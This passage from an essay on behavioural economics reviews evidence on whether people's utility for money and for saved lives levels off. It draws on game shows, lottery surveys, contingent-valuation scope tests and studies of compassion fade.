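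Part of the reason is that the odds in some of these games are hard to calculate. In *Card Sharks* and *Lingo* they change with every card or ball, and a contestant who is unsure of them may play safe for that reason alone. In *Jeopardy!* contestants bet on their own knowledge, so a risk-averse contestant who overestimates what they know may appear risk-neutral.

The way contestants are selected can also affect the results. *Jeopardy!* contestants are richer and better educated than average, and a given prize changes a rich person's wealth by a smaller proportion. The Italian producers turned away people with high incomes ("We would not select the wife of a jeweler"), while the American producers looked for lively personalities. In the Netherlands, the last two candidates could take a prize worth at least €20,000 and leave before the final quiz question, so the most cautious may never have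 reached the main game. Bombardini and Trebbi could partly check for selection effects because the Italian show at first invited its contestants and later drew them from applicants. They found no sign that the applicants were more willing to take risks than the invited contestants.

### Does utility bend, or do the odds count for less?

People may grow more cautious as stakes rise because they give less weight to the chance of winning when the prize is large, even if the shape of their utility function stays the same. To test whether decision weights or the utility function explain the caution, Fehr-Duda and colleagues asked 153 students in Beijing in 2005 for their certainty equivalents for gambles over gains. The outcomes ranged from 4 to 55 yuan in the small gambles and from 65 to 950 yuan in the large ones, and the top prize was about a month's allowance. The chance of the better outcome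 varied from 5% to 95%. Varying the prizes and the chances one at a time lets a statistical model estimate the utility curve and the decision weights separately.

The students were more cautious with the large gambles. They gave less weight to the better outcome, but the curvature of their utility hardly changed. By the model's estimates, they weighted a 10% chance of the better outcome as if it were 39% in small gambles and 30% in large ones, and a 50% chance as if it were 57% and 49%. The shift came entirely from about 73% of the students. The other 27% roughly maximized their expected winnings at both stake sizes. When Fehr-Duda and colleagues framed the same gambles as losses, caution did not rise systematically with the stakes.

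If this explanation is right, growing caution is weak evidence of a ceiling on utility. The students' estimated utility was a power function with an exponent of about 0.47, and such a function has no upper limit.

Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, reply that the power function may have created part of the result. A power function cannot make people proportionally more cautious as all prizes grow, so any such change has to show up in the weights. Fehr-Duda and colleagues say their finding also holds for more flexible functions, including the expo-power function. Bouchouicha and Vieider found a similar shift in weights in their own data when they used traditional functions. The function log(1 + γx)/γ, where x is the prize and γ sets how quickly the curve bends, fitted better, and with it the shift disappeared in their experiment with real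 money. Some of the shift remained in a second experiment with much larger, hypothetical sums.

The data do not require utility to have an upper limit. The relative risk aversion of Bouchouicha and Vieider's utility function is γx/(1 + γx), which rises with the prize x but always stays below 1. A person with this function becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, but their utility has no upper limit.

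### The pull of certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that people depart from expected utility theory when a sure fortune is on offer. He asked people to make two choices, each between an option A and an option B:

- A pays a sum X for certain. B pays five times X with a probability of 10%, X with a probability of 89%, and nothing with a probability of 1%.
- A pays X with a probability of 11%. B pays five times X with a probability of 10%.

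The choices differ only in an 89% chance of X, which both options include in the first choice and neither includes in the second. Someone who maximizes expected utility must therefore choose A both times or B both times, whether or not their utility has a ceiling. But many people take the sure sum in the first choice and the chance at the larger prize in the second. Allais set X at 100 million old francs, about $3.25 million today, because he thought the effect appeared only when the sums were large compared with a person's wealth.

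*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with students in Nairobi, who each made one choice for real money. X was 100 shillings (about 80 cents) for some students and 10,000 shillings (about $80) for others. The game with the larger X could pay $400, or four to five months' income.

| | Took A in the first choice | Took A in the second choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
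| X = 80 cents | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| X = $80 | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |

The higher stakes made people more cautious in both choices, but the gap between the choices also more than doubled. No utility function can explain the gap, so a sure fortune must attract people partly because it is certain. Someone who keeps a million dollars and refuses a chance at five million may be avoiding the small risk of getting nothing, even if the extra four million would be worth a great deal to them.

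In the second choice, about a third of the students preferred an 11% chance of $80 to a 10% chance of $400. If they were maximizing expected utility, they must have found $400 at most 10% better than $80. Their median income was about $80 a month, so it is hard to believe that their utility levelled off so early. Some of them may have misjudged the odds or just liked the option with the higher chance of winning.

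Gneezy and colleagues also asked other students to make the large-sum choices hypothetically. In the first choice 48% chose A, and in the second 17% did. These answers were closer to the real high-stakes choices than the real low-stakes choices were. This result is more encouraging than Holt and Laury's for researchers who want to ask about sums they could never pay, but the students still underestimated how cautious people are with real money.

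### Large losses

A person can also refuse a gamble because of what they might lose. Researchers rarely study large real losses, since few people would agree to take part. In *Averting risk in the face of large losses* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2006), students in Barcelona earned €30 to €90 in a quiz and returned four months later, when most had come to think of the money as their own. They then chose between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. When the gamble carried an 80% chance of losing, 91% of them took it with €3 at stake, but only 37% did with €90 at stake. When the chance was 20%, the share fell from 86% to 33%.

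Fehr-Duda and colleagues found no such pattern, perhaps because they gave their students money to cover the losses. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also cite a 1980 study in which most business managers became risk-averse when a loss would be ruinous. As with Bernoulli's man who stakes his entire fortune, this caution is not evidence that utility has a ceiling.

### How far is a million dollars from a ceiling?

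In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz observed that few people would turn down $1 million for a 10% chance of $10 million. This is surely true, but someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, would also keep the million. They would give it up only for a 10% chance of about $2.6 quadrillion or more, which exceeds all the wealth in the world.

Whether a million-dollar prize can reveal a bound on utility depends on how high the bound is. Suppose a person owns $100,000 and has a constant relative risk aversion of 2. They would rather have another $100,000 for sure than a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large, and choices on a television show can test that. If their risk aversion is 1.5, the sure sum is $300,000, which is still within the range of the Dutch show. If it is 1.05, the sure sum is about $105 billion, roughly 100,000 times a million-dollar prize.

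Choices about smaller prizes can hardly reveal such a high ceiling. A coin flip between nothing and $5 million is worth about $548,000 to someone who owns $100,000 if their relative risk aversion is 1.05, and $686,000 if it is 0.95 and they have no ceiling. Game-show estimates of relative risk aversion change by far more than this 0.1 difference when the assumption about contestants' wealth or foresight changes.

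## How much money do people say they want?

The social psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked people in 33 countries to choose among imaginary prizes of up to $100 billion, which no experiment could pay out. Most chose far less. Taken literally, these answers mean that most people's utility for money stops rising somewhere below $100 million.

### Eight lotteries

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) surveyed 7,860 people in 42 community samples. They asked each person to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", whether or not it was achievable, and to choose one of eight hypothetical lottery prizes for that life. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. The largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

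*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains why Bain and Bongiorno used lotteries. People who think about getting a fortune may also think about long hours, risky investments or crime, and want less money for that reason. Bain and Bongiorno also told people that the chance of winning was the same in every lottery, so picking a smaller prize wouldn't improve their odds.

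In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, and was below a quarter overall, according to Bain's later essay *Is modern economics built on a lie?* People who chose $100 billion tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. The choice was also more common in countries where people accept inequality and emphasize the group more. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose it, compared with fewer than 20% of people in the UK. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

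### If people meant it literally

An advantage of these choices over the gambles in experiments and game shows is that attitudes to risk cannot affect them. If every lottery has the same chance p of winning, the expected utility of each is p·u(prize) + (1−p)·u(nothing), so the best lottery is the one whose prize has the highest utility, whatever p is. This remains true if people give p too much or too little weight.

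Someone who picks $10 million over $100 billion must therefore find the larger sum no better. If they find the two equally good, their utility has a point of satiation as well as a ceiling. If they prefer the $10 million, their utility falls at some point as they get richer.

Choosing $100 billion is far less informative. Bain and Bongiorno describe the people who chose it as having unlimited wants, but someone with a bounded utility function such as x/(1+x) would choose it too. So the popularity of the top prize in Indonesia is no evidence that Indonesians have unbounded utility.

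Most of the others probably had a narrower question in mind and didn't mean their answer literally, because the winner of $100 billion could keep $10 million and give the rest away. If it costs $10,000 to save a life, the rest would save about ten million people. Someone who truly found $100 billion no better than $10 million would have to be indifferent to saving them, or expect giving the money away to be a terrible burden.

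### Other reasons to choose less

People may have named a sum that would be enough, even if they would have accepted more. In his 2022 article, Bain describes the question as how much money people wanted in their ideal life, but in his later essay he describes it as how much they would need to achieve it. The question was also about people's own lives, so they may have left out what they could do for others with the money.

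People may also dislike what comes with a fortune. The richest person in the world needs bodyguards, gets requests from strangers, and may wonder why their friends like them. These burdens could be enough to make someone choose $10 million over $100 billion if the extra money added little to their life, but the burdens would have to be enormous if the person had logarithmic utility. The step from $10 million to $100 billion multiplies wealth by 10,000, so it would add as much logarithmic utility as the step from $1,000 to $10 million. Hardly anyone would think these burdens are as bad as losing all but $1,000 of a $10 million fortune. If people sincerely turned down $100 billion for such reasons, their utility from spending money on themselves must flatten faster than a logarithm over this range. It could still be unbounded, because some unbounded functions grow more slowly than a logarithm.

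People may also have answered modestly because asking for $100 billion looks greedy, and they gave up nothing by asking for less in a hypothetical question. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rate helping others as a more important value than other people did. They may have felt they had to justify their choice, or helping others may be the main thing left to do with that much money.

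Others may feel that a huge fortune comes at someone else's expense. Because the money was a lottery prize, respondents didn't have to imagine getting it through hard work or crime, but lottery winnings normally come from the other players. The top prize was more popular in countries that accept inequality, which is consistent with both this explanation and modesty.

The list of prizes may have influenced people's answers, since $10 million is the fourth of the eight prizes, near the middle. If people judged each prize by comparing it with the others, as students did in Post and colleagues' *Deal or No Deal* experiments, they would have chosen higher ideal amounts from a list that started at $1 million.

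Some of the answers also look too low to have been carefully considered. Quartz reports the study's calculation that $1 million comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78. Few people in a rich country would call that an ideal income. Those who chose $1 million probably expected to keep earning, or did not work out how long the money would last.

### Do new wants replace old ones?

Someone could sincerely believe that $10 million is enough, and then want more once they have it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people's material wants generally grow this way. He drew on American surveys that asked people which items on a card were part of "the good life", the life they would like to have, and which they already had.

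Easterlin (2003), in *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being*, compared three age groups' answers in 1978 with the same generations' answers in 1994. He counted ten expensive goods, including a home, a car, travel abroad and a swimming pool.

| Age in 1978 | Goods owned in 1978 | Goods owned in 1994 | Goods wanted in 1978 | Goods wanted in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
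| 30–44 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 45–59 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

By the end, the average number of goods people owned had risen by 0.8, and the number they wanted had risen by 1.0. In the youngest group, the share who wanted a vacation home rose from 26% to 47%, though only 3% had one by 1994. By contrast, among people in the youngest group who wanted children, the average number they had rose from one to two, but the number they wanted rose only from 2.3 to 2.4.

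*Income and Happiness* (Easterlin, 2001) suggests that people expect a higher income to make them happier because they imagine having it with their present wants. By the time they have the income, their wants have grown and they feel much the same as before. If this is right, their decision utility for money would keep rising even though their experienced utility did not. The amount of money a person calls ideal would also depend on how much they have when asked.

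However, the table doesn't show that owning more made people want more. In 1978 the oldest group owned nearly twice as many goods as the youngest but wanted the same number. Between 1978 and 1994 wants rose in every group, even the oldest, which had acquired almost nothing new. Perhaps Americans came to want more regardless of what they owned. In *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, Plagnol and Easterlin (2008) warn against comparing age groups within a single year, because older people grew up in poorer times and may have learned to want less. That could explain why the oldest group's wants were no higher in 1978, but not why they rose later.

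Income was also weakly correlated with the number of goods people wanted. In Easterlin's 2001 article, the correlation was −0.01 for the youngest group in 1978 and 0.08 for the same generation in 1994. For the middle group, it rose from 0.05 to 0.14.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analyzed all 11,865 respondents from the same series of surveys. They used people's reported incomes, whereas Easterlin had sometimes used education as a stand-in. About a third of respondents had no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and this share grew between the 1970s and the 1990s.

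These results contradict the claim that everyone always wants more, but they conflict less with Easterlin's findings than they seem to. Easterlin also thought that, at any given time, richer people come closer to having what they want. He claimed that a person's wants grow as that person becomes richer.

The list of ten goods can't show whether wants are limited. A family with a house, two cars and a pool may have everything they want from the list and still want a bigger house. And because the list stops at ten goods, it could never show that wants grow without limit.

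By Bain's account, economists responded to the lottery study mainly by citing Easterlin's work, and then resisted publishing the reanalysis. Reviewers told Bain and Bongiorno that overturning a founding principle of economics requires very strong evidence, and that ten goods cannot cover everything people want. Bain sees a double standard, because the same list had been good enough for Easterlin. One journal's chief editor rejected the article, saying that "the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small". Bain concludes that textbooks teach students something economists do not believe.

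This is only Bain's account, and the editor's position is more reasonable than he allows. Economics does not need the assumption that wants are unlimited, though textbooks often state it. People with limited wants still have to choose between them if they cannot afford them all, and almost nobody can. For the same reason, economists' success in explaining ordinary purchases is no evidence that people would still want more money if they had $10 million.

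### Ideal happiness and ideal lifespans

People also set limits on other good things. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of health, happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. The averages were mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness.

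Hornsey and colleagues defined 100 on the happiness scale as "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who would want to grieve for a dead parent has a good reason to choose less. Most people also chose less than complete health, which is harder to explain. Some may have thought they would learn too little about hardship if they were never ill, but others probably found a perfect score unrealistic, even though the question was about an ideal.

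People could write in any number for their ideal IQ and lifespan. Their average ideal IQ was about 123, after Hornsey and colleagues capped a few extremely high answers. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal aging and 120 years with a "magic pill of eternal youth". Even with the pill, only 29.3% wanted to live forever.

Taken literally, an answer of 120 means that the person would rather die at that age than stay young and go on living. Some people may mean this, for instance because they don't want to outlive everyone they love. But someone who gives this answer at 40 might well want another year when they are 119 and in perfect health, and another one after that. People also seem to have started from a normal lifespan and gone somewhat higher. If they do the same with money, their ideal depends on which fortunes seem normal to them.

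Stated lifespans were not very stable either. Hornsey and colleagues repeated the survey in 27 countries, with 5,650 people who had passed an attention check. With the youth pill, the median for Peru rose from 150 years to 500 between the two surveys, while the median for China fell from about 200 to 120. The difference between cultures was more stable. In places strongly influenced by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism, the median was 100 years in both surveys, compared with 150 elsewhere. Hornsey and colleagues think these traditions encourage moderation. They note that a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale cannot explain the gap, since the lifespan question had no scale.

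They also asked people to write in an ideal yearly income. This would have avoided the problem with Bain and Bongiorno's list of prizes, but they discarded the answers because some people seemed to have given weekly or monthly figures.

### Would people turn the money down?

Stated ideals cover sums that no experiment can offer, but people lose nothing by giving an answer they would not act on.

A follow-up question could test how seriously they meant it. Suppose someone who chose $10 million wins it, and the organizers privately and unconditionally offer to exchange it for $100 million. Refusing would be strong evidence of satiation, but a winner who accepted would have originally named only a sum that was enough for a very good life. Most people would probably accept, if only because they could give the extra $90 million to their children or to charity.

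The behavior of rich people supports the same conclusion. Anyone who has $50 million and thinks $10 million is ideal can give away the other $40 million, but few do. People who become that rich may have wanted more money than others from the start, which weakens this evidence. Still, the very wealthy report being at least as satisfied with their lives as other people, so they have little obvious reason to regret having more than most people call ideal.

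The answers reveal little about people's decision utility for money as a whole, which also depends on what they would do for others. They are better evidence about what people want to spend on themselves. Many people apparently cannot think of much that $100 billion would add to their own lives once they had $10 million. This is consistent with a ceiling on the utility of their own consumption, but also with utility that keeps rising very slowly.

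## Does willingness to pay rise with the number of lives or animals saved?

Some researchers measure willingness to pay by asking people the most they would pay to save birds or human lives. If every life saved adds to a person's utility, this amount should rise with the number saved. In the best-known study of this kind, it hardly rose.

In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 adults in two shopping malls near Atlanta. They explained that migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and that nets over the ponds would save them. Each person saw only one figure for the number of birds the nets would save a year (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000), and wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets in higher prices.

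| Birds saved each year | Share of the bird population, as people read it | Answers used | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

These often-quoted averages are correct, but they leave out 350 of the 1,205 answers. Most of those 350 people gave no number or wrote zero in apparent protest. The other exclusions include 49 answers that the researchers dropped as implausibly high. Other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusion.

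Average willingness to pay is $8 higher for the largest programme than for the smallest, with a margin of error of about $29. The true increase could therefore be almost 50%, but the number of birds increased a hundredfold.

The amounts are also far too high to be prices for birds. If each of the roughly 95 million American households at the time had paid $80, the total would have been $7.6 billion, or $3.8 million for each of the 2,000 birds.

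### A dispute that began with an oil spill

Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, which may have killed 250,000 birds. That same year, a US court broadened the damages that polluters could owe for "nonuse" value, the value people place on nature apart from any use they make of it. Market prices don't reflect this value, so economists estimate it by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay. Exxon faced a large claim and hired researchers to test the method. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass.

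The US government then convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel said it would judge a survey unreliable if people's answers responded inadequately to the size of the damage (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*). Since then, researchers have routinely run scope tests, in which separate groups value different quantities of the same good.

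In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that answers stay flat because people are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and a small cause can provide as much of it as a large one. In their telephone survey, one group would pay an average of $136 for better environmental services, another $152 for better disaster preparedness, and a third $123 for just better rescue equipment and staff. When the first group divided up its $136, it gave only $14 to rescue equipment and staff, about a ninth of what the third group would pay for them alone.

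Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replied that the first group had no reason to think that "environmental services" included so much disaster relief. He also pointed out that, in standard theory, people pay less for a good if they have already paid for others. But this effect would have to be very strong to explain a ninefold gap between sums this small.

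Carson was more successful against another famous example, Kahneman and Knetsch's report that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson measured the original graph and found a difference of about 50%. He also listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups paid significantly more for a larger good, such as preventing more deaths in car accidents. He thought that when answers didn't rise with the size of the good, the causes were small samples, vague descriptions and hurried interviews. He still counted the bird study as evidence of insensitivity.

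His list shows that people sometimes respond to quantity. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because researchers sometimes redesign a survey after a pilot fails and then report that the new version passes.

Carson also argued that motives don't matter to an economist, as long as people would really pay. That is reasonable for a court that has to put a price on damage. But if people are paying for the feeling of contributing, their payments measure the utility of contributing and are weak evidence of how they value the birds.

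Both sides of the debate over contingent valuation had money at stake. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, notes that many of the method's defenders worked for the State of Alaska, and that BP funded a book criticizing it after the company's 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He discloses that he worked for Florida in its case against BP.

### How much should payments rise?

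A survey passes a scope test if people pay detectably more for the larger good, even if only slightly more. Economists measure the response by the scope elasticity, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the quantity rises by 1%. The elasticity is 1 if payments are proportional to the quantity and 0 if they are flat. In the bird study it was about 0.02.

More recent estimates are higher. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found elasticities from 0.13 to 0.58 for expanding renewable energy in Norway. Chung (2025) asked separate groups about protecting 20% or 50% of the Amazon rainforest, after showing them a video or a virtual-reality presentation. The elasticity was about 0.58 in both formats, so people would pay roughly 70% more to protect two and a half times as much forest.

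None of these values implies a ceiling, because willingness to pay grows without limit at any constant elasticity above zero. At 0.02, though, doubling willingness to pay would take about a quadrillion times as many birds. Willingness to pay levels off only if the elasticity falls towards zero as the quantity grows, and a study that tests only two or three quantities can hardly detect that.

Researchers also haven't agreed on how large a response must be to be believable. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed the scope tests and suggested thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, which Whitehead considers arbitrary. Dugstad and colleagues point out that standard theory allows elasticities as close to zero as one likes.

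Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that made it possible to judge whether the response to scope was large enough. They favour an adding-up test. If a woman would pay $40 to clean one lake and, having paid for it, another $10 to clean a second, she should pay $50 to clean both at once. People with bounded utility still pass this test, because a second lake that is worth little to them also adds little to what they would pay for both. A failure therefore means that the answers don't come from any stable utility function or aren't truthful, so it can't be a sign of bounded utility.

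The answers in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) failed the test badly, with the values of four successive improvements in water quality adding up to about three times the value of the whole package. However, the data were poor. Whitehead reports that the key estimate was $434, with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062. In *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, he used three other statistical methods, and two of them showed no significant difference between the whole and the sum of the parts. Because the estimates are so imprecise, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the answers add up.

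The dispute continues. According to the OECD, the economist Jerry Hausman concluded in 2012 that people "invent their answers on the fly", and other economists published rebuttals.

### Small changes in the risk of death

Surveys about human lives usually ask people what they would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Standard theory makes a much sharper prediction about these answers. Someone who would pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 should pay almost exactly $200 to lower it by 2 in 100,000. The larger reduction is worth twice as much because expected utility is proportional to probability, and an extra $100 is too little to change how much most people value a dollar.

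People should be willing to pay more for a larger reduction in risk, whether or not their utility has a ceiling. If they aren't, they are probably having trouble with small probabilities.

The evidence supports this explanation. Carson cites a study in which people paid more for larger reductions in the risk from drinking water, but also early work on food safety in which the size of the risk made no clear difference. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham used a survey about car safety to test whether pictures help people understand small risks. People who saw no picture did not reliably pay more for larger risk reductions. People who saw a suitable picture did, and their payments were close to proportional to the reduction when the picture was an array of dots. An array of dots can help people understand a very small number, but it is unlikely to change how much they want to live.

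### One child or eight

Charitable donations may even fall as the number of people in need rises. In *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014), Swedish students read about a poor seven-year-old girl named Rokia, a nine-year-old boy named Moussa, or both. They said they would give an average of 37.7 kronor to one child but only 26.3 to the two together. Another group, who could give away real money they had just earned, gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. Västfjäll and colleagues call this decline compassion fade. They think people feel most strongly about a single child and give according to their feelings.

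If these donations measured utility, helping Rokia and Moussa would be worse than helping Rokia alone, which hardly anyone believes. Donors also have little reason to give more to two children than to one, because the two have to share the gift and thirty kronor buys about the same amount of food and schooling in either case.

An earlier experiment by the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov avoids this problem because treating eight sick children cost the same in total as treating one, so a donation did more good when it went to the group. Yet people offered an average of 53 shekels for one identified child and only 30 for eight identified children. Psychologists call this preference for a single victim the singularity effect.

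Kogut and Ritov had only about 28 people in each group. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,835 Americans in a replication, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, and the effect disappeared. Average willingness to contribute, on the replication's own scale, was 2.75 for one identified child and 2.72 for eight.

Majumder and colleagues also list recent tests with mixed results. In one test, people gave more help to three adults than to one. In another, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one. A third found a weak singularity effect in intended donations but not in actual ones. Evidence is also weak for the related claim that people give more to identified victims. A meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of 0.05, and a re-analysis that corrected for publication bias reduced it to 0.002.

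There is now little reason to believe that people generally give less as the number of victims grows. But the replication provides no evidence that they give more. Participants gave no more to help eight children than to help one, even though the same money would have saved eight times as many lives.

### A household budget flattens the curve

Payments can level off even if a person's utility for lives does not. Suppose a household has $50,000 a year and gets logarithmic utility from spending it on itself. It values every life it saves equally, with no upper limit, and would pay $5,000, a tenth of its income, to save one stranger. With logarithmic utility, each further life is worth another tenth of whatever is left, so the household would pay

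50,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) dollars

to save n lives. That comes to about $32,600 for ten lives and $49,999 for a hundred. For a million lives it would still pay no more than $50,000, or five cents each. An observer who treated these payments as utility would conclude that the household hardly cares whether it saves a hundred people or a million, when in fact it considers the second ten thousand times as good.

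Income alone can't explain the bird study, though. By the same reasoning, a household with $50,000 that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should pay about $7,400 to save 200,000. But few people regard their whole income as available for waterfowl. If a household spends at most $100 a year on wildlife and would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, it can pay at most $20 more to save any larger number. The averages of $80, $78 and $88 fit such a small budget quite well.

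Researchers can also lower the maximum willingness to pay in their data by excluding high answers. Desvousges and colleagues discarded answers above a quarter of the person's income. This is a sensible way to remove jokes and mistakes, but it would also remove anyone who was really willing to pay that much.

More generally, people's answers depend on how much they can pay. An early version of *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues) drew on more than 400 studies and estimated that people with 1% more income would pay about 0.8% more for the benefits of nature. So a rich person and a poor person who care equally about birds will probably give different answers.

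### Fair shares, doubts and missing comparisons

Many people may simply name what seems a decent contribution. The median answer in the bird study was $25 in all three groups, which is a normal amount to give to a good cause. Someone who thinks every household should do its part may offer that sum however many birds are in danger, and expect other households to provide the rest. Their answer then depends on what they consider their fair share, so it can stay the same even if they would much rather save 200,000 birds than 2,000.

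People may also doubt that a large programme will work. A programme that would save twice as many animals but seems half as likely to succeed is worth no more to someone who cares about the expected number saved. Carson describes a study in which people would pay less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them. They probably didn't believe anyone could preserve them all.

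Another difficulty is that someone asked only about saving 2,000 birds can't tell whether that is a lot. The percentages in the bird study may have made this worse, because "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" both sound small. Carson reports that when the same person values several quantities, they almost always offer to pay more for larger ones. Critics reply that people then raise their answers just to seem consistent.

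A survey about Mono Lake in California suggests that there is more to it. People valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. Someone who was merely trying to look consistent would have paid more for more water each time. (How people's answers change when they compare quantities side by side is a large subject of its own.)

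### Lives against the nation's money

Household budgets matter much less when people decide what the whole country should spend. A $10 billion regulation costs only about $30 per American. Branden Johnson and Adam Finkel asked 600 Americans to make such trade-offs. Some learned that a regulation would prolong 10, 100 or 1,000 lives, and stated the national cost they would accept. Others learned that it would cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion, and stated how many lives it would have to prolong. Each person considered all three sizes.

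In both versions, a tenfold increase in the given number usually changed people's answers by less than a factor of ten. The table shows what follows if each answer is five times the one before. The answers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Johnson and Finkel found.

| Lives given | Cost accepted | Value per life | Cost given | Lives demanded | Value per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
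| 10 | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million | 10 | $10 million |
| 100 | $500 million | $5 million | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million | $10 billion | 250 | $40 million |

Respondents' answers rose less than proportionally with the size of the regulation. Because the value per life is the cost divided by the number of lives, it fell as the regulation grew when people stated a cost, and rose when they stated a number of lives. Averaged over both versions, it rose. Some groups of respondents, however, gave proportional answers or even changed their answers by more than a factor of ten.

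No single way of valuing lives and national costs, with or without a ceiling, can produce both results, but a tendency to adjust any numerical answer too little can. A researcher who used only the first version might conclude that each further life counts for less, and perhaps that the utility of saving lives has a ceiling. If that were so, people in the second version would have demanded more than ten times as many lives to justify ten times the cost. They generally demanded less than ten times as many.

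## Does each further life count for less when people judge or gamble over lives?

The amount people will pay to save lives depends partly on their budget and on what they consider their fair share. Researchers can avoid both influences by asking people to judge rescues that someone else pays for, or to choose between a certain rescue and a risky one.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 students to imagine they were officials in a small developing country. The students compared programmes for roads or jobs at home with programmes to bring clean water to Rwandan refugees suffering from cholera. Each water programme would save 4,500 lives, but one camp held 11,000 refugees and the other 250,000. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers favour the refugees, the average rating was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the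 large one. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger one, and 42% saw no difference.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. Just as a candle brightens a sunny room less noticeably than a dark one, 4,500 lives may seem to matter less next to 250,000.

In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane with equipment that would keep about 1,500 refugees alive. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. These ratings are a poor measure of utility, though. When a plane had a 60% chance of working, the expected number of lives saved fell by 40%, but the average rating fell by only 6%.

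Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated both studies with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. In all three replications of the comparison with roads and jobs, people favoured the larger camp, the reverse of the original result. In both replications of the plane study, people again preferred to help small camps, though in one the effect was less than half its original size. The results of the two studies may differ because people were given different information. In the plane study, they learned what share of a camp's need each plane would meet, such as 45% or 2%. In the other study, they learned only the size of the camp, and a larger camp may suggest a worse emergency.

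### Why a preference for proportions is not a falling value per life

Neither the original result nor its reversal shows whether each further life counts for less. Both water programmes saved 4,500 people, so anyone whose utility depends only on the number saved should rate them equally, whether their utility curve is straight, flattening or bounded. A researcher has to vary the number of people saved to learn how utility changes with it.

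Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, varied the number of people saved slightly in a small study in Vienna. One project would feed 102 of 115 people at risk of starvation, and the other 105 of 247. About two thirds of the participants chose to save 102. A ceiling on the value of lives can't explain this choice, because even someone whose utility was near its ceiling would rather save 105 people than 102. When the same participants saw graphs of how aid might grow with the number of people in need, most preferred a straight line.

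People can have good reasons to care about proportions. Dickert and colleagues point out that saving nearly everyone in a group may allow the group to survive. They also note that saving 80% of the people in danger is clearly a good result, while saving 80 lives is hard to judge without knowing how many were in danger.

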